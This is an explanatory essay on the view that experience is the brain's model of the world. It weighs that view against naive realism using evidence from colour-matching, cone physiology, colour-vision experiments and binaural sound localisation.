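# Is conscious experience a model of reality made by the brain? The evidence from the senses

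## The claim that experience is the brain's model of the world

Many neuroscientists and philosophers hold that people experience a model of the world that the brain builds from sensory signals, and never the world itself. Consciousness, on this view, is what the model is like for the creature that has it. This position, which can be called the inside-view account, has roots in nineteenth-century physiology. Its defenders usually support it with facts about how the eyes, ears, skin and brain work.

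Someone in a garden looks at a ripe strawberry and hears a friend speak somewhere to the left. The redness seems to lie on the surface of the fruit and the voice seems to be over where the friend is, and seeing and hearing seem just to reveal them. On the inside-view account, there is a real strawberry reflecting light and a real friend making the air vibrate, but the look of the red and the heard direction of the voice belong to the brain's way of representing them. A creature with different eyes or a different brain could stand on the same spot and have a different experience, and neither it nor the person would be mistaken.

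The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the one who has it, such as how red looks or how a trumpet sounds. Philosophers disagree about where it comes from. According to Adam Pautz's *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism* (2014), most scientists still locate qualities such as colours and smells in the head, while many philosophers now locate them in the physical world and think that the brain merely reveals them. These philosophers include naive realists, who think that when someone sees a strawberry, the strawberry and its colour are part of the experience itself.

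The inside-view account contains three claims of increasing strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence for the weakest for evidence for the strongest. The weakest is that experience depends on biology, so a change in the eyes or the brain can change what an experience is like. Hardly anyone denies this. A stronger claim is that experience consists in representing the world. On this view, for the strawberry to look red to someone is simply for that person to represent it as red, in the way peculiar to experience. The strongest claim is that consciousness is having, or being, such a model of the world.

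Some philosophers accept only part of this claim. Pautz's *Experiences Are Representations* classes Ned Block, Brian McLaughlin and David Papineau as tying experience closely to the brain but treating it as an inner state whose character doesn't consist in representing anything. Someone can also accept that human experience consists in representing but doubt that representing is enough for consciousness. A barometer's needle represents the air pressure, and can misrepresent it, but few people think barometers are conscious.

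### From Helmholtz to Seth

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894) gave the idea its first scientific form. He started from his teacher Johannes Müller's law that each sensory nerve produces only its own kind of sensation, whatever stimulates it. An electric current through the eye or a blow to the eyeball makes a person see light, just as light itself does. Conversely, the same radiation looks like light to the eye and feels like heat to the skin. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz concluded from such cases that sensations are "signs, not images" of their causes. Unlike an image, a sign does not have to resemble its object in any respect, as long as the same object produces the same sign under the same conditions.

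Such signs are still useful. Helmholtz gave the example of a berry that forms both red pigment and sugar as it ripens. Someone who repeatedly finds that the berries that look red also taste sweet has learned something true about them, even if neither sensation resembles anything in the fruit.

Helmholtz thought that people get from such signs to a world of objects by unconscious inference. The nerves deliver only effects, and the mind infers a likely cause from them without being aware of doing so. Patton, in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, gives the example of a long shadow on a pavement at dusk. A walker who knows cities sees the shadow of a building, and when part of the shadow's edge moves, sees a window opening. If the walker then notices a harbour across the road, they see a ship and a sail instead, even though the shadow itself need not have changed.

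As Patton reads him, Helmholtz studied visual experience to find out what truth there is in perception, so it would be a stretch to call his view a theory of consciousness. But he firmly held that experience depends on biology. He thought it senseless to ask whether the pigment vermilion is really red. Normal eyes react to it with a sensation of red. A colour-blind person sees it as black or a dark grey-yellow, which is the correct reaction for that kind of eye.

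The word "model" came later, in the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His favourite example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that adds together oscillations of various frequencies to closely reproduce the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. Craik proposed that the nervous system does something similar. The sense organs translate outside events into neural patterns, these patterns interact, and the nervous system translates the result back into action. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can test those actions in its head, which is safer and takes less effort than testing them in the world.

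This asks for more than Helmholtz's signs do. A sign has only to be reliable, while a model has to share enough of the structure of its object that one can work out from the model what the object will do next. (Helmholtz did allow one respect in which perceptions can agree with reality, namely the order of events in time.)

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its *vehicle* is the physical thing that represents, such as the pulleys in Craik's tide predictor or neural activity in a brain. Its *content* is how it represents things to be, for instance that high water comes at noon. Discussions of the brain often confuse the two, but a vehicle need not look like what it represents, just as dry pulleys can represent the tide. Pautz notes that the names "Ned" and "Fred" resemble each other whether or not the two men do. Similarly, the brain activity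 that represents a strawberry need not be red or strawberry-shaped, and a brain area that gives a lot of room to the hand does not thereby represent the hand as large.

Craik wrote about thought and prediction, and hardly discussed sensory experience in his chapter. He called the neural evidence scanty. He wrote that the idea, if it was right, would attribute consciousness to matter organised in certain ways, but he set this aside as remote speculation.

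Richard Gregory, a psychologist at Bristol, applied the idea to seeing. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, he called it "a small step" from Helmholtz's unconscious inference to the view that perceptions are hypotheses, which predict features of an object that the senses have not picked up. The eye cannot register hardness, weight or whether something is good to eat, yet a strawberry looks soft and edible before anyone has touched it. In *Brainy mind*, Gregory (1998) insisted that these hypotheses are coded descriptions, closer to language, rather than pictures.

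Gregory's best example is the hollow mask. The inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face with its nose sticking out, even to people who know that the mask is hollow. This representation is false, and it is strong evidence that stored assumptions about faces shape what people see. It is weaker evidence about consciousness, since it leaves open why a hypothesis about a face should come with any experience at all. Gregory guessed that vivid sensations serve to distinguish the present from memory and anticipation, but he acknowledged that this guess "does not begin to explain" how brain processes produce them.

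The psychologist Susan Blackmore (1986) made the strongest version of this claim in *What it's like to be a mental model*. She proposed that consciousness belongs to models, not to the brains or people that build them, and that being conscious is "simply what it is like being a representation" of the world. In her view, all such models are conscious, and even a brief, simple one in the retina has a brief, simple consciousness. One brain can therefore support many consciousnesses at once. What a person calls "I" is only the most complex and stable of these models, which combines body, self and surroundings and which Blackmore named "me-now". The person becomes aware of the contents of another model only when "me-now" can incorporate that model.

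Blackmore proposed this at a convention of parapsychologists as a way to think about meditation and mystical states. The proposal included no experiment that might count for or against consciousness in a retina, and it is hard to imagine one. But it is admirably explicit, and it shows a difficulty with the strongest claim. If a model is conscious simply by being a model, it is not obvious how to rule out consciousness in Kelvin's pulleys. Later theorists such as Thomas Metzinger have tried to say what more a model needs to be conscious.

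Talk of a model in the head also raises the question of who is looking at it. A small observer inside the skull would explain nothing, because the observer's experience would need a model and an observer of its own. Philosophers call this imaginary figure a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The inside-view account doesn't need one. For Blackmore the "I" is itself a model, so there is no separate observer, and to represent a tiger, as Pautz uses the term, is not to view a tiger-like picture in an "internal cinema". Neuroscientists use the same word for something that exists but doesn't observe anything. The *sensory homunculus* is the distorted map of the body surface in the somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that receives signals from the skin.

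The best-known recent version of this claim comes from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who describes perception as "controlled hallucination". According to Closer To Truth's *Seth's Beast Machine Theory*, Seth heard the phrase from the psychologist Chris Frith and traced it to a seminar that Ramesh Jain gave in the 1990s. The theory behind it is predictive processing, and Lundh (2026), reviewing *Being You. A New Science of Consciousness*, describes how Seth thinks it works. Suppose there may be a gorilla in the distance. The brain uses a generative model to predict the sensory signals it would receive if a gorilla were there, and compares them with the signals that actually arrive. It then revises its guess to reduce the difference, which is called the prediction error. The brain gives less weight to signals it estimates to be unreliable, such as those from a first glance from far away, and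 paying attention increases their weight.

So far this is a theory about how the brain arrives at a percept. Seth adds that people consciously perceive the predictions themselves, and that incoming signals only keep those predictions in line. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*, he called this addition "still really a hypothesis". His example was a sheet of white paper, which still looks white when someone carries it from a yellowish room into bluish daylight, although the light it reflects into the eye has changed a good deal. This shows that the colour people see is not a simple readout of the light. Seth also concludes that the colour is not a property of the paper, but the example does not establish that. The paper's surface stays the same when it is carried outside, and so does the way it looks, which is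 what one would expect if vision were tracking a stable feature of the surface.

Critics have mostly objected to the word "hallucination". The philosopher Dan Zahavi, whom Lundh quotes, argues that the view undermines itself. Scientists learn about brains through their senses, so if the senses deliver only what the brain makes up, the brain is made up too. This would be a good objection if Seth thought the world did not constrain the brain's model, but he thinks it does. "It's the world doing the controlling, really," he told The Irish Times. Lundh similarly answers Zahavi that the brain keeps testing its constructions against what the senses deliver.

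Thompson's objection in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination* is harder to answer. He accepts predictive models of what the brain contributes to perception, but he rejects identifying what a person perceives with the content of a model in the brain. On his view, the whole animal perceives, in its dealings with its surroundings. He writes that putting perception inside the brain is like putting flying inside the bird's wings. A bird needs wings to fly, and any change to them changes its flight, but it doesn't follow that the flight is in the wings. Claims about how experience depends on the brain could therefore all be true without answering his objection.

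### The argument in steps

The case for the inside-view account from the senses runs as follows.

1. What an experience is like varies with the make-up of the senses and the brain, even while the world stays fixed.
2. If experience were a plain view of the world, it would not vary in this way.
3. The best explanation of the variation is that what people experience is a model which the brain makes.
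4. Being conscious is what this model is like from within.

Four facts about the human senses can serve as evidence for the opening premise. The eye has three types of cone, the cells for colour vision, and physically different lights look the same if each type responds equally to them. The brain works out whether a sound comes from the left or the right largely by comparing what reaches the two ears. In the somatosensory cortex's map of the body, the lips and fingertips take up far more space than the back. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through separate cell groups in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex, whereas signals from the nose can reach the cortex without passing through the thalamus first.

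The argument above is a reconstruction, as no single author seems to have combined these four facts. Helmholtz argued from colour mixing and the behaviour of the sensory nerves, and Gregory from illusions. Pautz, who has probably given the most careful recent argument of this general kind, draws on pain, loudness, smell and colour. He concludes that experiences are representations, which is a much weaker claim than that consciousness is a model.

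The step from variation in experience to an inner model is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well the rival explanations do, and naive realists and defenders of inner states both have some good arguments. The final step, from the model to conscious experience, needs a different kind of support. Someone can accept that the brain makes a model, and that the model explains why experience varies as it does, and still ask why there is anything it is like to have it. Facts about cones or ears don't bear directly on that question. The link between model and experience has to come from either a theory of why some models are conscious or a decision, like Blackmore's, to say that all of them are.

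### Selection and internal dependence

The premise most open to attack is that a plain view of the world would not vary with biology, because even a plain view would show less to an animal with more limited senses. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of variation. In *Naïve Realism v Representationalism*, Pautz separates two roles that biology might play.

The weaker role is *selection*, in which the nervous system determines which of the world's many properties an animal detects. Pigeons are sensitive to ultraviolet light and people are not, so a pigeon that looks at the strawberry may see colours no human can imagine. Naive realists can accept this, because they can say that the pigeon and the person perceive different properties that were there all along. John Campbell, a naive realist, describes the function of the brain's processing as "just to reveal the world to us".

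The stronger role is *internal dependence*, in which the brain affects experience beyond determining what the creature detects. Pautz imagines two people whose eyes respond to exactly the same property of the same object, in a way that is biologically normal for each. Only the later processing differs. Both look at purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf. In the first person, the brain's response to the ball is more like its response to the grapes than to the leaf, and this person sorts the ball with the grapes. The second person belongs to a species that evolved different wiring behind the eye. This person's brain response to the ball is more like its response to the leaf than to the grapes, so the ball is sorted with the leaf. The case is coherent, since a mercury thermometer and an electrical one also detect the same temperatures through quite different internal states.

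If internal dependence is true, the ball looks bluish to the first person and greenish to the second. If the brain only selects, the ball looks the same to both, since they detect the same thing despite the differences in their brains and behaviour. The case illustrates the disagreement but, as Pautz acknowledges, cannot settle it, because the second person is hypothetical. His conclusion that the two would see different colours is only as strong as the evidence that, in actual people, similarities among brain responses predict similarities among experiences better than similarities among the physical stimuli do.

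Pautz doubts that there are any uncontroversial cases of two real people who detect the same property but see it differently. A colour chip may look pure blue to one person and greenish blue to another, but a naive realist can reply, as Bill Fish has suggested, that the chip has more than one colour and each person picks up on a different one. The same reply is available for changes within a single viewer. Gregory describes a drawing of a folded corner that seems to flip in and out in depth while the image in the eye stays the same. When the corner points inward, a grey patch on it can look considerably lighter, because the viewer now takes it for a shadow. This seems to show internal dependence, but someone who rejects internal dependence can still say that one of the two appearances is an illusion, or that attention has moved from one feature of the page to another.

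This flexibility limits what the four sensory facts can prove. A dog has two types of cone and a person has three, and the strawberry looks different to them, but they also detect different things about the light it reflects. The difference in their cones is therefore compatible with selection alone. Evidence that the brain does more than select has to come from processing that happens after the sensory receptors.

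## Colour-matching experiments and the three cone types

In a colour-matching experiment, an observer looks at a small disc of light split down the middle. One half shows a test light, such as an orange from a narrow part of the spectrum. The other half shows a mixture of three lights, usually red, green and blue, and the observer turns each one up or down until the two halves look the same. The disc in the early experiments was two degrees across, according to the *Field Guide to Colorimetry and Fundamental Color Modeling*. That is about the width of a thumb at arm's length. The observer only has to judge whether the two halves differ, and doesn't have to name any colour or describe what it is like.

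People with normal colour vision can match a very wide range of lights in this way, even when the mixture has no wavelength in common with the test light. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*. The two lights look the same because each of the three cone types responds equally to both. Television depends on metamers. To show a lemon, the screen emits a mixture of red and green light that looks like the yellow of the fruit.

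The physicist James Clerk Maxwell began with a spinning top, on which sectors of coloured paper blur into a single colour. According to the University of Aberdeen's account, he found that three coloured sectors were enough for a match, and that the match still held when he changed only the brightness of the illumination. He then built a "colour box" that used light from the spectrum instead of paper, and published his measurements in *On the Theory of Compound Colours* (1860). He could write each match as C ≡ aR + bG + cB, where C is the test light and a, b and c are the amounts of the three chosen lights. The two main observers, J and K, were Maxwell and his wife Katherine, according to National Museums Scotland.

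In the late 1920s W. David Wright measured how ten observers matched the colours of the spectrum, and John Guild did the same with seven more. The Colour Group's *W.D. Wright Obituary* describes these results as the basis of the international standard for measuring colour, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted in 1931. The sample was only seventeen people, but the two men worked independently with different equipment, and their results were almost identical once Guild converted them to the same three lights.

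For some test lights, no setting of the three lights gives a match. For example, every mixture of the blue and green lights looks paler than a pure blue-green test light. The observer can get a match by shining some of the red light onto the test half, which makes it paler too. The red then counts as a negative amount in the equation.

### Why three lights are enough

A cone responds to the number of photons (particles of light) it absorbs. A photon's wavelength affects how likely the cone is to absorb it, but does not affect the response once it is absorbed. A dim light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well can therefore have exactly the same effect as a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly. Because of this principle, called univariance, colour vision has to compare the signals of different cones, as *It's not easy seeing green* explains.

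The three types of cone are sensitive to short (S), middle (M) and long (L) wavelengths, with peaks near 430, 530 and 560 nanometres. To find how much light one type catches, one multiplies the intensity of the light at each wavelength by the cone's sensitivity there, and adds up the results. This is a linear map: doubling a light doubles all three catches, and adding two lights adds their catches. (A cone's electrical response is not proportional to its catch, but equal catches give equal responses, and matching needs nothing more.)

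This is easier to see in a simplified example with only four bands of wavelength, from shortest to longest, where the cones and two lights are as follows.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of S cones | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of M cones | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of L cones | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Intensity of light A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Intensity of light B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

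For light A, the S cones catch 4×2 + 1×6 = 14, the M cones catch 2×6 + 3×2 + 1×6 = 24, and the L cones catch 1×6 + 3×2 + 2×6 = 24. For light B, the S cones catch 4×3 + 1×2 = 14, the M cones catch 2×2 + 3×6 + 1×2 = 24, and the L cones catch 1×2 + 3×6 + 2×2 = 24. Both lights give (14, 24, 24), so they are metamers. Later stages of the visual system cannot distinguish A from B because the cones respond identically to both.

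Subtracting A from B leaves (1, −4, 4, −4), a change in the light that has no effect on any of the three cone types. Adding positive or negative multiples of this change to A produces a family of metamers, which ranges from (1.5, 8, 0, 8), with no light in the third band, to (3.5, 0, 8, 0), with light only in the first and third. A real spectrum has far more than four bands but still produces only three cone responses, so a real eye misses many more such changes. A fourth receptor that absorbed only the third band would catch 2 from light A and 6 from light B, so an animal with that receptor could in principle tell them apart.

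The same arithmetic explains why three adjustable lights suffice. A match requires three equalities, one for each cone type, and the amounts of the three lights are the three unknowns. There is exactly one solution as long as no two of the lights can mix to match the third, but some of the amounts may be negative. For example, if the test light is one unit of band 3 and the adjustable lights are in bands 1, 2 and 4, the solution is one unit of band 2, one unit of band 4 and minus a quarter of a unit of band 1. The negative amount means that the observer would have to add a quarter of a unit of band 1 to the test light.

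Metamers prove that human vision loses information about light, but selection also predicts this loss, so metamers are weak evidence for an inner model. A naive realist can say that lights A and B really share a property, the power to excite human cones in the proportions 14 : 24 : 24, and that the eye reveals this property while missing the rest. Objects really have some properties that matter only to people, such as being within a person's reach, so this property can be real even though only someone interested in human eyes would group A with B.

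Matching experiments also can't show what a match looks like to the person who makes it. If everything that looked red to Maxwell had looked green to Katherine, and vice versa, they could still have set the dials the same way.

### Opponent coding and the colour circle

One cone's response can't determine colour on its own, so neurons further along have to compare responses from different cones. According to *Plasticity in perception*, these comparisons begin in the retina. One pathway adds the L and M signals to measure brightness. A second takes the difference between L and M, and a third takes the difference between S and the combined L and M signals. In the second and third pathways, signals from some cone types excite a neuron and signals from others inhibit it, so scientists call the arrangement *opponent coding*.

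The physiologist Ewald Hering had already argued for something similar in the nineteenth century, based on how colours look. A colour can be a reddish yellow or a bluish green, but it does not seem able to be a reddish green or a yellowish blue. Hering concluded that vision works with opposed pairs, red against green and blue against yellow. The pathways that leave the retina match his pairs only roughly. Lights that vary only in the difference between L and M range from pinkish red to blue-green, rather than from pure red to pure green. Further processing must therefore occur between these pathways and the colours people see.

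Opponent coding helps to explain why violet and red look rather alike, although they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Wavelengths form a line, but when people arrange colours by how similar they seem, they produce a circle, in which purple fills the gap between violet and red. Purple light is always a mixture of wavelengths. An arrangement of a sense's qualities by similarity is called a *quality space*.

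In the toy eye, only band 1 gives a strong S response, and only band 4 gives a larger response in the L cones than in the M cones. No single band does both, but a mixture of equal parts of bands 1 and 4 does, with catches of (4, 1, 2). More generally, ignoring overall brightness reduces three catches to two comparisons, so each light can be plotted as a point on a plane. White lies somewhere in the middle, and hue corresponds roughly to a light's direction from white. These directions form a circle. Single wavelengths cover most of it, and mixtures of the two ends of the spectrum cover the rest.

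The three cone catches already allow for the purples, which join the two ends of the spectrum into a ring, before any neuron compares the catches. The colour circle alone is therefore not enough to show that the brain creates the ring, or that colour experience has internal dependence. The cones don't explain the finer structure, such as why yellow looks like a colour in its own right and not like a mixture of red and green. Studies that compare the similarity of colours with responses in the cortex test for internal dependence more directly.

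### Adding a pigment to the retina

The common forms of colour blindness arise in the cones. About 2.4% of people, almost all male, are dichromats, who can match any light by mixing only two others, according to *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness*. Their vision reduces a spectrum to two numbers instead of three. If the toy eye had no L cones, one unit of light in band 3 would look the same as three units in band 4, since each gives a catch of 0 in the S cones and 3 in the M cones. With L cones, the eye could tell them apart, because the L catches would be 3 and 6.

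A milder form, anomalous trichromacy, affects about 6% of men of European descent. These men have three types of cone, but the sensitivity of one is shifted, so two of the types respond very similarly. This is better described as a difference in which colours they can tell apart than as a deficiency, which is the usual view. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, used pairs of colours that were nearly metamers for normal observers but not for men with deuteranomaly, the more common type of anomalous trichromacy. Many of these men could readily see differences that people with normal colour vision could not.

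In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues tested what happens when a colour-blind animal acquires the missing pigment as an adult. Their squirrel monkeys had been red–green colour blind since birth because they lacked the gene for the L pigment. The researchers injected a virus carrying the human version of this gene under the retinas of two of the monkeys. They estimated that 15–36% of these monkeys' M cones then also produced the L pigment, which changed the wavelengths those cones responded to.

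To earn juice, the monkeys had to find and touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones on a screen. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. In more than a year of testing before the treatment, both monkeys found blue and yellow patches easily but always failed with certain blue-green and red-violet ones. About 20 weeks after the injections they began to find these too, and they could still do so more than two years later. A female monkey with natural three-cone vision did better, and the treated monkeys needed the colours to be more than two and a half times as strong as she did.

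The team's controls were fairly thorough for such a small experiment. Untreated colour-blind monkeys kept failing the colour tests. One monkey received an earlier, weaker version of the treatment, which had no measurable effect on the cones, and its colour vision was unchanged a year later. Mancuso and colleagues also checked whether the treatment had only shifted which blue-green the monkeys confused with grey. A dichromat with S and L cones confuses a slightly different blue-green with grey than one with S and M cones does, so they tested the wavelengths in between, and the monkeys could tell these from grey as well.

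The new ability appeared at about the time the virus should have been producing plenty of pigment. Mancuso and colleagues concluded that the brain had not needed rewiring, and suggested that the new signals might have used circuits that already served blue and yellow. This fits selection well, because the new receptor made new differences between lights detectable, and an adult brain that had never received such signals could use them straight away.

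However, we cannot tell what a monkey experiences from the colours it can discriminate. The treated monkeys might now see red and green much as people do, or some new variation on their old blues and yellows, or something no human has ever seen. Their brains must respond differently to a blue-green patch and a grey one, since their behaviour differs, but we can infer little from this about what the difference is like for them. Mancuso and colleagues accept that they cannot know whether the monkeys have "new internal sensations of red and green".

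If a third pigment can extend a monkey's colour vision, a fourth might extend a person's. About 12% of women carry a gene for anomalous trichromacy on one of their two X chromosomes. Each cone uses only one of these chromosomes, so these women have four types of cone. In *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010) studied 24 carriers of deuteranomaly and 7 of protanomaly, the rarer type. They found these women through their colour-deficient children, mostly sons.

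In the main test, each woman saw three brief flashes, two of pure orange and one of a red-green mixture, and had to pick the mixture. For anyone with normal colour vision, the mixture is a metamer of the orange at some ratio of red to green, and people start to guess near that ratio. Of the 25 carriers who took this test, 24 made errors around such a ratio, as the controls did. The other, cDa29, made no errors at any ratio and did equally well on a retest two months later. She was also the only carrier who rejected every match on a standard clinical instrument.

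Another test used painted discs that deuteranomalous men tend to see as two different sets and other people do not. Four of the nine carriers who took it gave ratings that reflected this difference, and none of the 16 controls did. cDa29 was one of the four, but the other three had failed the flash test.

Her genes suggest that the peaks of her anomalous pigment and her normal L pigment are well separated, by about 12 nanometres. But another carrier had a gap of 11 nanometres and showed nothing unusual. Jordan and colleagues therefore doubt that well-spaced pigments are enough for what they call strong tetrachromacy, in which four independent cone signals are available to the cortex. Other possible factors they mention include the proportions of the different cones and masking of the extra signal by a strong ordinary one. Whatever the reason, the retina of most carriers picks up a difference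 that is lost later, so selection evidently doesn't happen only in the receptors.

### A colour that no ordinary light produces

All these cases depend on which pigments are in the eye. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) left the pigments as they were and controlled which cones received light. They tried to send the brain a signal from M cones alone, which it never normally receives. The sensitivity of M cones lies between those of L and S cones and overlaps with them completely, so any ordinary light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both.

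The researchers first identified the type of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a patch of retina in each of five people. They then tracked eye movements with almost invisible infrared light and aimed about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light per second at chosen cones. Each person saw a small square, less than a degree across, a little to the side of where they were looking.

By aiming a laser that ordinarily looks green at different cones, the team could make the square look orange, yellow, green or blue-green. When they aimed only at M cones, people saw an extremely saturated blue-green, which the team named "olo". To show that olo lay outside the normal range, they used the matching experiment, collecting 222 matches across the various colours. Every subject who compared olo with nearly pure spectral light had to add white to olo before the two would match. Like adding red to a test light, this brings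 the colour within the range that ordinary light can match, so olo must be more saturated than any blue-green that ordinary light can produce. As a control, the team sometimes moved each dose of light two cones away from its target without telling the subjects, and the square then took on the laser's ordinary colour.

Three of the five subjects co-authored the paper, although they did not know which trials were controls. The best fit to the data also suggests that only a third of the light that the cones absorbed went into the intended ones, so nobody has yet seen the colour that M cones alone would produce.

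Olo shows that the colour someone sees depends on which cones absorb the light, and not just on the wavelength. It also counts somewhat against naive realism, because neither the laser light nor anything else in the room is olo-coloured. Naive realists can reply that their theory is about ordinary perception, not laboratory illusions, but then they need another account of how people can experience a colour without ever having looked at anything of that colour. One possible answer is that olo is only an extension of familiar colours, much as someone might imagine a brighter light than any they have seen. The subjects' descriptions of olo as "teal", "green" or "green, a little blue" give this some support, since they place it beyond the known colours but in a familiar direction.

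However, the experiment changes only the signals that enter the visual system. Everything after the cones works as usual, so olo doesn't test internal dependence. Fong and colleagues propose stimulating the cones of a red–green colour-blind person as if some of them contained the missing pigment. This would fill the gap in the monkey study, because a person could describe the result.

### Different eyes that see the same yellow

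The proportions of the cone types vary widely among people with normal colour vision. Heidi Hofer and colleagues mapped the cones of eight people for *Organization of the human trichromatic cone mosaic* (2005). Among the men with normal colour vision, the ratio of L to M cones ranged from 1.1:1 to 16.5:1, and a carrier of a red–green deficiency had a ratio of only 0.37:1. If a light's appearance depended only on the total response of each cone type, the world should look much redder to a man with sixteen L cones for every M cone than to a man with equal numbers.

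A person's ratio of L to M cones doesn't seem to affect their "unique yellow", the wavelength that looks yellow without any tinge of red or green. People can set this wavelength very precisely. In *Color Perception Is Mediated by a Plastic Neural Mechanism*, Neitz, Carroll and colleagues (2002) measured it in 32 people whose cone ratios differed by a factor of about 25. The ratios did not correlate significantly with unique yellow. They accounted for about 3% of the variation, which could easily be chance.

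Neitz and colleagues think that the visual system adjusts the weight it gives to each type of cone. Unique yellow should be the point at which the L and M signals cancel out. With equal weights, the sensitivities of the two pigments put this point at about 545 nanometres, but the average person's unique yellow is at 578. To move the point to 578, the L signal must have only 0.64 times the weight of the M signal. In average daylight, M cones absorb about six or seven photons for every ten that L cones absorb, so the weighting seems to be roughly what is needed for average daylight to look neutral. On this theory, experience of the surroundings sets the balance, and people with very different retinas end up with the same unique yellow because they live in the same light.

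To test this, the researchers had four people wear coloured lenses or goggles, or sit in a room with coloured lighting, for 4 to 12 hours a day. Each morning, before the next session, they measured each person's unique yellow under normal conditions. It moved a little further from its starting point over successive days, until subjects consistently called some wavelengths green that they had previously called red. The shift lasted for one to two weeks after the filters came off, so it was not an ordinary after-image. Electrical recordings from one subject's retina showed no change in the cones' contributions. Another subject wore a red filter over one eye and a cover over the other, and unique yellow shifted in the covered eye too. This suggests that the adjustment happens at least partly in the brain, after the signals from the two eyes combine.

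When a light is too small for this averaging to work, the differences between retinas reappear. Hofer, Singer and Williams (2005), in *Different sensations from cones with the same photopigment*, showed five people dim flashes less than half the width of a cone. People with more L cones reported more red flashes, and people with more M cones tended to report more green ones. Each person needed white and at least five hue names to describe flashes of a single wavelength. They even reported blue or purple at wavelengths that S cones barely absorb. Hofer and colleagues concluded that cones with the same pigment can produce different sensations. Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018), in *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, stimulated individual cones and found that most L and M cones consistently produced white. So Müller's law, that each sensory nerve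 has its own kind of sensation, does not extend to the types of cone. The colour a person sees when an L cone is excited depends on the circuits it feeds, and is not always red.

Olo is the more surprising result, but the cone ratios are probably better evidence that colour experience depends on internal processing. A naive realist can easily accept the finding, on its own, that people with different retinas see the same yellow. The visual system seems to correct for its own peculiarities so that everyone can see the same colours, as one would expect if its job were to reveal them. The filter experiment is harder for a naive realist to explain, because the light looked different even though the cones and the test light stayed the same and only the later weighting changed.

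This evidence is limited because only four people wore the filters and unique yellow is a single point on the colour circle. Two people who both set it at 578 nanometres might still experience yellow quite differently. A defender of selection can also say that the shifted yellow was an illusion, caused by a visual system temporarily out of adjustment, since the shift wore off within a couple of weeks. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that a change in processing after the cones can alter how a light looks.

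## Listening experiments and the brain's comparison of two ears

A friend's voice can plainly seem to come from the left, even though no part of the inner ear corresponds to that direction. The eye's lens forms an image, so light from different directions lands on different parts of the retina, and a touch on the hand excites nerves in the hand. The cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, sorts sound by frequency instead. A high note moves one end of its basilar membrane and a low note the other, wherever the note comes from. This membrane has no systematic map of space, as Grothe, Pecka and McAlpine point out in *Mechanisms of Sound Localization in Mammals* (2010). The brain therefore has to work out where a sound is, which it does largely by comparing the signals from the two ears.

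### Differences in time and level

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. It is usually also louder there, because the head blocks some of it on the way to the right ear. The head blocks short waves more than long ones. A 500 Hz tone has waves about 69 centimetres long, which bend round the head easily, while the waves of a 5,000 Hz tone are only about 7 centimetres long. People therefore rely mainly on arrival times for low frequencies and on differences in loudness for high ones, a division that *The plastic ear and perceptual relearning in auditory spatial perception* (Carlile, 2014) traces to the physicist Lord Rayleigh. *Partial Learning in Human Sound Localization With Asymmetric Ears* (Bremen, van der Willigen and colleagues, 2026) reports that timing works best below about 1,500 Hz and loudness above about 3,000 Hz.

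The time difference follows from simple geometry if one treats the head as a sphere with an ear on each side. Let r be the radius of the head, c the speed of sound, and θ the angle (in radians) between straight ahead and a distant source. The near ear is closer to the source than the centre of the head is, by r sin θ. To get to the far ear, the sound has to follow the curve of the head for an extra distance of rθ. Adding the two distances and dividing by the speed of sound gives

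time difference = (r/c)(θ + sin θ).

With a head radius r of 8.75 cm and a speed of sound c of 343 m/s, r/c is about 255 microseconds (millionths of a second). A source directly to one side, at 90° or 1.571 radians, gives a difference in arrival time of about 656 microseconds. A source 1° from straight ahead gives about 9 microseconds. Real heads are not spheres, but the calculated maximum is close to the human range of about 600 microseconds that Carr and MacLeod (2010) give in *Microseconds Matter*.

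People can use differences near the bottom of this range. For *Web-based psychoacoustics*, 200 people listened over the internet to a 500 Hz tone that jumped from one side to the other. They needed a time difference of about 28 microseconds, which a source about 3° off centre would produce, to get the direction of the jump right three times out of four. People do better under good conditions. Smith and Price (2014), in *Modelling of Human Low Frequency Sound Localization Acuity*, give an accuracy of around 1° for low tones straight ahead, or about 9 microseconds by the formula. A single nerve impulse lasts more than a hundred times as long. The brain seems to detect such small differences by pooling many neurons, and Physics Today (1999) gave estimates of 6 to 40 neurons for each third-octave band.

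The formula also helps explain why people are worse at locating sounds off to the side. Close to 90°, moving the source by one degree changes the time difference by only about 4.5 microseconds, half as much as straight ahead. Smith and Price's modelling suggests that the smallest time difference people notice is about the same in every direction, and that the shape of the head therefore accounts for most of the loss of accuracy.

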